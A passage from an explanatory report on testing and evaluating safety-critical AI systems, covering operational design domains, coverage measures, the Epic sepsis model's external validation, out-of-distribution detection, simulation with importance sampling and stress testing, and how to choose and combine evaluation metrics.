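Exposure estimates have to come from somewhere, and so does the ODD itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from records of past operation. Their method gives each recorded condition an affinity function, which equals 1 at the record and falls toward 0 with distance. The overall affinity of a new condition x is

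α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x))

where α₁ to α_N are the values contributed by the N records. Two records that contribute 0.5 each give 0.75 together. A condition is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which the developers set using records they have held back, so that only a chosen share of valid conditions will fall outside.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. They used 622,110 records for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and set a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions like those on record. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged in the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that belonged there, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. Wrongly excluding valid conditions is a reasonable way to err for a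 safety boundary. A simpler method, which accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape containing all the records, wrongly accepted 55% of the conditions in a region the researchers had deliberately excluded, compared with 4% for theirs.

They acknowledge that the result describes where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. For example, if a fleet habitually drove too fast past a school, the ODD derived from its data would include driving at that speed there.

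### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Each coverage figure described so far is the share of a list that the tests cover, so a test set can cover the whole list and still miss a danger that is not on it. The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this problem for road vehicles. It concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a working camera cannot distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

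The standard divides scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. Engineers can respond to a known hazardous scenario by changing the design, narrowing the ODD or showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must first discover unknown hazardous scenarios, through varied road driving, simulation or reports from vehicles in use. Known safe scenarios are used to check that the vehicle still behaves safely after later changes. Unknown safe scenarios do no harm, but engineers can't tell them apart from unknown hazardous ones in advance. The goal is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the unknown group, engineers have to argue that it is acceptable without having seen the scenarios.

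Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may be very hard because rare events could have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, each kind of event may be extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that together they cause a large share of the failures.

Suppose a vehicle meets a situation it can't handle once every 100,000 miles, so that 10 million miles of testing produces about 100 of these encounters. The benefit of fixing what the testing reveals depends on how many kinds of situation there are. If there are ten kinds, each arising once in a million miles, the testing will probably reveal all of them, and fixing them removes the problem. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 10 billion miles, nearly all of the encounters will be of different kinds, and fixing every one lowers the failure rate by about 0.1%.

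The logs do differ in how often a surprise repeats. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared only once. That share would be close to zero in the ten-kind example and close to one in the 100,000-kind example. A developer who keeps recording new kinds of surprise has good reason to expect more, whatever the coverage figure. But the estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts surprises into kinds, and a new city can introduce new kinds.

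### Coverage inside the software

Testers can also measure how thoroughly tests exercise the program's code. For aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic, the guidance document DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). MC/DC requires tests to make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

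Suppose a shuttle's software brakes if someone presses the emergency button, or if there is an obstacle ahead and the shuttle is moving. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Button pressed | Obstacle ahead | Shuttle moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and second rows differ only in the obstacle, the first and third only in movement, and the second and fourth only in the button. The outcome changes within each pair. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. MC/DC is good at exposing untested logic, but it cannot reveal a condition that the programmer forgot to write, such as a truck reversing toward a shuttle that has already stopped.

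Code coverage is also of little use for testing a neural network. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can execute nearly all the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. Other researchers soon added finer measures, including a version of MC/DC for groups of neurons.

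Researchers hoped that test sets with higher coverage would find more faults. Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no strong relationship between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in sets of natural images. They suggested that earlier successes had come from the search for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network, and not from the coverage measure guiding that search. Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated altered images with and without a reward for raising coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images and led the network to predict a narrower range of classes.

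Later researchers have mostly looked for measures that reflect the variety of the inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif, Briand and colleagues, 2023) compared coverage with the geometric diversity of a test set, which is roughly how widely its images spread out when described by their visual features. Diversity was a much better guide to how many faults a set would find, and it was quicker to compute. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) still looked inside the network but measured how the neurons of a layer vary together, and this measure tracked the diversity of the tests more closely than older measures did. A high neuron coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing, and a developer would do better to show that the inputs are varied and match the ODD.

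### How the Epic sepsis model failed to transfer

The sepsis model that the White House cited shows what can happen when a system moves to a new setting. Epic, an American maker of health record software, built it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from information in the patient's record. Epic's documents reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

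Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used the scores it had already calculated for 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis, identified from clinical criteria, occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a later warning is of little use.

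The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the sepsis cases) whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Differences between the patients were probably only part of the explanation. Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, so the two evaluations also tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the alert threshold as a hospital would before using the model. Tuning can reduce missed cases while increasing false alarms, or the reverse, but it does not change the AUC.

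Evidence from other hospitals suggests that the setting mattered too. Lyons and colleagues (2023) evaluated the model at nine hospitals in a single network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, with worse results where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. Wong and colleagues found that as COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the share of patients at 24 hospitals who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, although the model had not changed.

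In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch, but it also gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so test results from one hospital no longer apply to another.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) raised a further doubt about the original version. When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, which usually means the clinician already suspects infection. The model seems to have learned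 partly from clinicians' suspicions. Testing on more patients would not have revealed this unless the testers had also excluded scores from after those points.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

Since testing cannot cover everything, developers also use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise when a system has left the conditions they tested. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in its training data, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar images would probably miss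 that failure.

Some limits are easy to monitor. A vehicle can measure rainfall or its position and compare the reading with the ODD. Detecting subtler changes, such as a camera that has begun to blur, requires statistically comparing current inputs with earlier data. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their affinity score for this, with a warning as the score falls and a stronger response when it reaches the threshold. Another method uses the model's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) found that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, though the difference is far from reliable.

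Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail in unexpected ways. Nalisnick, Matsukawa, Teh and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then used them to estimate how probable new images were. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. A developer who had tested a detector based on these probabilities only on other unfamiliar images might have missed this, so the detector needs broad testing as well.

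Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is outside the domain, and the detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it will flag about 51, of which only about one is outside the domain. A hospital that used such a detector to supervise a sepsis model could worsen the alert fatigue it was trying to reduce. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

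An alarm is useful only if the system has time to respond safely. ISO therefore wants a vehicle to predict when it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), so that it can slow down, hand over to a person or stop. A car at 70 km/h travels about 19 metres every second. If its detector recognises fog only after the camera's view is blocked, the car has to brake without usable images of the road ahead.

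## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Some dangers seldom arise during road tests, and many of these are too risky to stage with real people. Developers therefore combine public-road driving with closed-track tests and simulation.

### What each setting offers

| Setting | What testers control | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every road user and condition in the model | Computing time, and the work of building and checking the model | Anything the model lacks or gets wrong |
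| Closed track | The road layout and the staged events | A vehicle, site, equipment and staff for every run | Most of the variety of real traffic |
| Public road | The route and the time of day | Vehicles, staff and some risk to the public | Most rare dangers, because they seldom arise |

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests using both a track and a simulator at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. On the track, a robot platform, low enough for a car to drive over, carried a child-sized dummy into the path of a Tesla. The researchers had time for only five cases in each of two scenarios, and the Tesla passed all ten. By the zero-failure bound, ten runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%, even if the cases were a random sample. In simulation, they ran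 about 3,500 laps with a different vehicle, which took about 936 hours on several cloud servers.

They also combined the two settings. A real car drove around the empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic for it to react to. This tests real brakes and steering without endangering anyone. But the researchers sent the positions of the virtual vehicles straight to the driving software, so the test could not show whether the car's sensors would have detected them.

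Simulations also differ in whether the vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the software responds to a recording that stays the same whatever it decides. In a closed-loop test, braking late brings the vehicle closer to a truck ahead. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a driving simulator, points out that open-loop scores miss errors that build up through such interactions.

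### Estimating a rare failure rate

Plain simulation has the same sampling problem as road testing. A count of 100 failures is typically off by about 10%, so estimating a failure rate of one in a million runs that precisely takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real traffic, and q(x) their probability in the test. The tester draws n runs from q and calculates

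estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. Suppose a truck reverses without stopping on one real trip in 10,000, but in half of the simulated trips. Each simulated trip with such a truck then has a weight of 1/5,000. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, all of them with such a truck, the estimated collision rate is 50/1,000 × 1/5,000, or one in 100,000 trips.

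If a sampling scheme makes every kind of failure 10,000 times as frequent, the system that fails once in a million runs will fail once in 100, and about 10,000 runs will produce the 100 failures. Each one counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, to correct for the increased frequency.

This saving depends on the weights being constant. If a few failures have much larger weights than the rest, they dominate the sum, and the tester needs more runs. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the ideal scheme would sample only failures, in proportion to how likely each is in reality. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so the tester would need to know that rate before designing the test.

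A scheme that overlooks a type of failure can produce an estimate that is too low but appears precise. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs, and half of the failures involve trucks and half involve cyclists. The scheme makes truck failures 20,000 times as frequent but doesn't change the frequency of cyclist failures. A test of 10,000 runs will produce about 100 failures, all involving trucks, and the tester will report a failure rate of 0.5 in a million, give or take 10%, which is half the true rate.

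Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the scheme gives every possible failure some chance of occurring, but this only means that the average estimate over many repeated tests is correct. About one test in 200 would include a cyclist failure, with a weight close to 1 that would raise the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The other 199 would give an estimate of half the true rate, and a developer usually runs only one test. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a similar result for a common family of sampling schemes, in which the measured error does not reveal the underestimate.

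Testers can limit the damage by drawing some runs from ordinary traffic. If they draw a tenth of the runs this way, no run's weight can exceed 10. But a test of 10,000 runs would still almost certainly include none of the cyclists.

### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to fix a system needs examples of its failures, even if nobody knows how often they occur. A search for examples can succeed by finding the same weakness a thousand times, whereas an estimate of the failure rate has to account for every important type of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) warns that search methods may settle on a single type. Finding examples can still help with estimating the rate, because designing a good sampling scheme usually requires many of them, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes.

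Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk, starting 35 metres away and travelling at about 11 metres per second. A search program controls a pedestrian's movements and the amount of error in the car's sensor readings. The program improves by reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of actions and favouring those that score well.

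The program loses points at each step, more for less likely actions, and loses a very large number if the run ends without a collision. The step penalties are based on the logarithms of the actions' probabilities, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The best score therefore goes to the most probable sequence that ends in a collision. Without the penalty for unlikely actions, the program might make the pedestrian jump in front of the car every time. Koren and colleagues also suggest a penalty for the final distance between car and pedestrian, which guides the search before it has found any collision.

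If the search finds the most likely failure, no other sequence leading to failure is more likely. This does not limit the total failure rate, because many slightly less likely sequences could add up to a much larger risk. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and the search can get stuck on a failure that is not the most likely one.

Adaptive stress testing can also produce failures that are of little use to engineers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that it tended to find collisions no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same types. They obtained a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the scoring. Another version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018)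 proposes using it to compare a system with an earlier baseline, so developers could use it to look for faults introduced by an update.

Other search methods change the weather, the road or the surrounding traffic. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) used a program that altered a simulated environment and found a failure in which dense fog disabled the car's perception and left it stopped mid-drive. Searches like this can easily produce unrealistic behaviour, such as several drivers cooperating to trap the vehicle. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to prevent this by retrieving records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

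### Faster estimates of crash rates

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to design an importance sampling scheme. The simulated drivers behave like recorded human drivers most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Training such a network is hard because almost all moments of driving are uneventful and provide no information about crashes. The researchers deleted those moments and joined up the rest. In a related experiment, this removed more than 99% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where ordinary training had made no progress.

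They compared how many test drives each method needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400-metre drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25-kilometre drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
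| Real car on a highway track with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Crashes in the two-lane test were about 20,000 times as frequent as in ordinary traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times faster because the weights were uneven.

Feng and colleagues could check that result because they had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The comparison mattered because another way of training the network had produced estimates that were too low. A developer who adopts the method to avoid running that many ordinary drives will not have them for comparison. The method also varied only the road geometry and the movements of other vehicles, not the weather.

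Members of the same group have since added fixed tests of basic skills, like those in a driving exam. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for unusual dangers could miss the weaknesses that cause such crashes.

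They applied both kinds of test to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. In one of the tests it failed, it hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of the cases, though the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling matters much more for vehicles nearly as safe as human drivers. The team acknowledges that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

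The simulated laps also revealed a fault that nobody had written a scenario for. When another car edged into a roundabout at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it.

Importance sampling now works on language models too. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a copy of a model so that it produces a chosen rare output more often, then weights the results to recover the original model's rate. For outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, estimates for the smaller of the two models tested were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This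 is imprecise, but it can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and each estimate applied to a single prompt.

### Simulators that learn from video

*WorldOcc* (2026) compares several ways of building a driving simulator. Some reconstruct recorded scenes and look realistic, but the other road users have no learned behaviour. Game engines provide road users who react, but the images look artificial. Generative simulators, often called world models, use neural networks to produce new scenes in response to the vehicle's actions.

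Waymo (2026) announced a world model that produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so it can simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. At the time, Waymo's vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation. The announcement includes many example scenes but no comparison between simulated and real outcomes.

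*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) makes such a comparison. It ranks six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in simulation and finds the same order in real vehicles for two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because higher simulator scores went with fewer real faults. This is encouraging, but with only six versions, a 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. Ranking versions correctly is also easier than predicting how often any of them will crash.

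A simulator used for safety testing must follow driving commands accurately as well as produce realistic images. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two world models, Vista and Epona, on 400 driving clips. Vista's videos scored slightly better on the standard measure of visual quality, but it carried out commanded manoeuvres only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona. The average error in position stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. A simulator with these errors could show a car avoiding a collision because the simulated car did not go where its software steered it.

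Oefinger and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, in which people rarely swerve hard or brake at the last moment. A driving system under test may do either, and the world model must then predict the result from few examples. Their proposed standard requires a simulator to respond to the vehicle's actions, specify the conditions and length of time for which its predictions hold, and reject tests outside those limits. Engineers must also be able to tell whether the simulator or the vehicle caused a failure. The standard's highest level requires measured agreement between simulated and real outcomes.

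### How engineers validate a simulator

The basic check is to run the same concrete scenario in simulation and in reality and measure the difference. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022) chose safety metrics for this comparison and validated their method with track tests at Transport Canada's test centre.

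The measured differences give an error bound. Suppose a simulator predicts the gap a shuttle leaves when it stops, and the prediction is within 0.4 metres of the real gap in 95% of paired runs. If the shuttle must leave at least 3 metres, a simulated gap of 3.1 metres does not show that it does. A simulated gap of 3.5 metres is much better evidence, provided the conditions resemble those of the paired runs, which they would not if those runs were on dry asphalt and the shuttle had to stop on ice.

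Engineers can also check parts of a simulator separately. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave driving software real camera images and then simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decisions to go or stop matched on 99% of frames. This result supports using the simulated images, but it does not show whether simulated traffic reacts correctly.

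Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by comparing its crash rate with Michigan's. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the state's recorded rate of 3.00. But the recorded crashes come from people driving among other people, and people may behave differently around an automated vehicle.

ISO (2026) published a common procedure, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on 7 October. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, meaning how to show that the environment is suitable for evaluating automated driving. It covers open-loop and closed-loop tests, and ISO's summary of the draft included hybrid tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulation. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels:

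- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process used to develop it
- the way testers use it

Each level addresses a different way simulated evidence can be unreliable. An environment may match track tests poorly, it may match them at first but become less accurate after a careless software update, or it may be accurate for emergency braking but be used to judge lane changes in heavy rain. Manufacturers can use the standard to support evidence under new UN rules, which require credible test environments.

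The standard does not cover validating component models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, so developers have to check these separately. It also does not assess the driving system, so a vehicle can perform badly in a fully qualified environment. Daniel Quirke of the driverless-car developer Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it but hoped it would come to cover the latest simulation methods.

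### How much of the evidence simulation can carry

One argument for relying mainly on simulation is that road testing requires many miles of driving, which a fleet would in principle have to repeat after every software update. In simulation, a developer can rerun a test on each new version, stage collisions without hurting anyone, and use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs. No other method allows a comparable amount of testing before release.

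Simulated traffic can produce combinations of events that no designer listed, as the roundabout fault shows, but only from elements already in the model. Critics are therefore largely right that a simulator tests only what its designers modelled. If no simulated truck reverses into a one-way alley, as the driver in Las Vegas regularly did, more runs will not reveal how the shuttle responds. World models can generate a wider range of events, but developers have little real data for checking the strangest ones.

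Errors in the assumed frequencies also bias the estimate. In importance sampling, p(x) comes from a model of real traffic. If drivers in the model run red lights half as often as real drivers do, the estimated rate of the resulting collisions will be about half the true rate, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

Simulation can therefore supply most of the evidence about how a vehicle responds to situations that developers understand and have modelled accurately. Road driving is still needed to find out what else happens and how often. It can also test the simulator's predictions of events that are common enough to count. If a simulator predicts one episode of hard braking per 1,000 miles and the fleet records five in that distance, a few thousand miles are enough to show that something is wrong. Agreement on hard braking would be weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, since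 it can get everyday braking right and still be wrong about rare fatal crashes.

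## Choosing and combining metrics

After testing a system across many conditions, testers must decide which metrics to compute from the results. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) starts with an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a system that always answers "no" could score about as well. If 0.2% of people have melanoma, that system is right for 99,800 out of 100,000 people, which is 99.8% accuracy, but it misses all 200 cancers.

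Compare an app that catches 95% of melanomas and clears 95% of healthy people:

| | Has melanoma | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| App says yes | 190 | 4,990 |
| App says no | 10 | 94,810 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of real cases the system finds, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, also 95%. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 190 of 5,180, or about 4%. The negative predictive value is the share of "no" answers that are right, here more than 99.9%.

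This app is 95% accurate, which is less accurate than the system that always outputs "no". The news report behind the 99.8% figure described accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which sounds more like negative predictive value, but the system that always outputs "no" would also score 99.8% on that measure.

Predictive values depend on who takes the test. In a clinic where 20% of patients have melanoma, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value, or precision, of 83%. If a developer measures precision in such a clinic and then sells the app to the public, the figure will be accurate for the clinic but badly misleading for its new users.

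### Which errors count

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide an evaluation into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to use and what level counts as good enough. They argue that each choice involves a judgement about which harms matter, even when the people making it consider it technical.

Accuracy, for example, counts a missed melanoma and a harmless mole sent for a check-up as equal errors. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives a system that always answers "no" a score of 50%, the same as a coin toss. It corrects for the rarity of the disease but doesn't account for how bad each error is.

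A tester can instead weight the errors, by counting each missed cancer as equal to U false alarms. The app in the table finds 190 cancers that the always-"no" system misses but raises 4,990 false alarms, so it does less harm than that system only if U is above about 26. Most people would probably accept that a missed melanoma is worse than 26 unnecessary appointments. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such number means assuming that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

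### Averages and minimum requirements

A tester with several metrics has to combine them or judge them separately. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR/(P + R). A melanoma detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses four melanomas in ten and the second misses one in ten. An adjustable weight lets the developer favour recall, but it acts non-linearly, so an outsider will struggle to work out what trade-off the developer made.

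A weighted average is easier to read, but a good result on one measure can compensate for a bad result on another. Take two invented melanoma detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, light skin | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity, dark skin | 78% | 88% | 85% |
| Specificity | 95% | 86% | 85% |
| Average | 90% | 88% | |

A has the higher average, but only B meets a minimum of 85% on each measure. Raising the weight on dark skin from a third to a half would also put B ahead, though only by one point, and the developer might choose the weights after seeing the results.

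For safety, minimum requirements seem the better default, because patients with dark skin gain nothing from A's results on other people. But with a minimum of 85%, a detector that scores 84.9% fails even if the test can't distinguish it from one that scores 85%. Minimums also don't show which of two passing systems is better, and someone still has to make a value judgement about how strict each one should be.

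Some benchmarks mix the two approaches. NAVSIM, which tests the planning software that chooses a vehicle's path, scores each four-second plan with a formula set out by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)/12

The first two terms can reduce a scene's score to zero if the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road, however comfortable the ride. But the published result is an average over many scenes, so a planner that crashes in two scenes out of 100 loses only about two points.

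### The data behind a figure

The third choice is which data to test on. Developers often try to make a test set representative by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in each part of the data. The choice of characteristics used to define these groups determines whose results the test will measure well. Stratifying by several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset. A test set with the right shares of women and Black patients may still contain hardly any Black women, so an error that affects them would go unnoticed.

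Test results also depend on how developers divide the data. When a dataset holds several photographs of each patient, dividing it by photograph can put the same person in both the training set and the test set. Dividing by patient gives a better estimate of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the kinds of image across the two sets.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show what a pooled figure can hide. They trained a vision model on road images and measured how many of the labelled people it found:

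| Conditions | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

The foggy cases are too few to change the pooled figure much or to give a precise estimate. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%, but people in the same photograph are not really independent. Even so, the whole interval lies below the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues attach a measure of uncertainty to each condition, so that an engineer can tell a proven weakness from a lack of data. For instance, the test set had only one truck in fog at night, and the model missed it, so a recall of 0% would be accurate but almost meaningless.

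Safety engineers often care most about the group with the worst score, but when there are many small groups, the lowest score will look bad by chance. If a detector found exactly 65% of people in every condition, and testers split the data into 20 groups of 22 people, the worst group would typically score around 45%. A low score in a small group is therefore a reason to collect more data from that group before drawing a conclusion.

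A system is robust if its answers stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. A melanoma app might be 95% accurate with each of five phone cameras but make its errors on different moles each time. It would then classify only 75% of moles correctly with all five, so a quarter of patients could get a different answer with another phone. The average accuracy, still 95%, would not show this.

Measuring calibration shows whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. If an app gives 1,000 moles a 10% probability of melanoma and is well calibrated, about 100 of them will be melanomas. If 300 are, a doctor who refers only patients above 20% will send home 300 people with cancer. The area under the curve, the ranking measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model, can't detect this problem because dividing every probability by three leaves the ranking unchanged.

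HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022, helped make reporting multiple metrics familiar for language models. Developers had often reported only accuracy, but HELM also measured calibration, robustness, fairness and several other qualities.

### Where to set the threshold

The fourth choice is how well the app must perform. The obvious starting point is to compare it with dermatologists, but their performance varies, so the developer must decide whether to match the average dermatologist or the best. The required performance also depends on the app's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that an app should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly checks of high-risk patients, but might not need to perform as well if it supplements visits to a general practitioner. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems but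 doesn't give a number.

Sampling error complicates the decision. An app that finds 190 of 200 melanomas has a measured sensitivity of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. If the required minimum is 93%, the app passes when judged by its estimate but fails if the whole interval must meet the minimum. The stricter rule protects patients from inadequate apps that pass by chance, but it will also keep out some good systems until their developers run larger trials.

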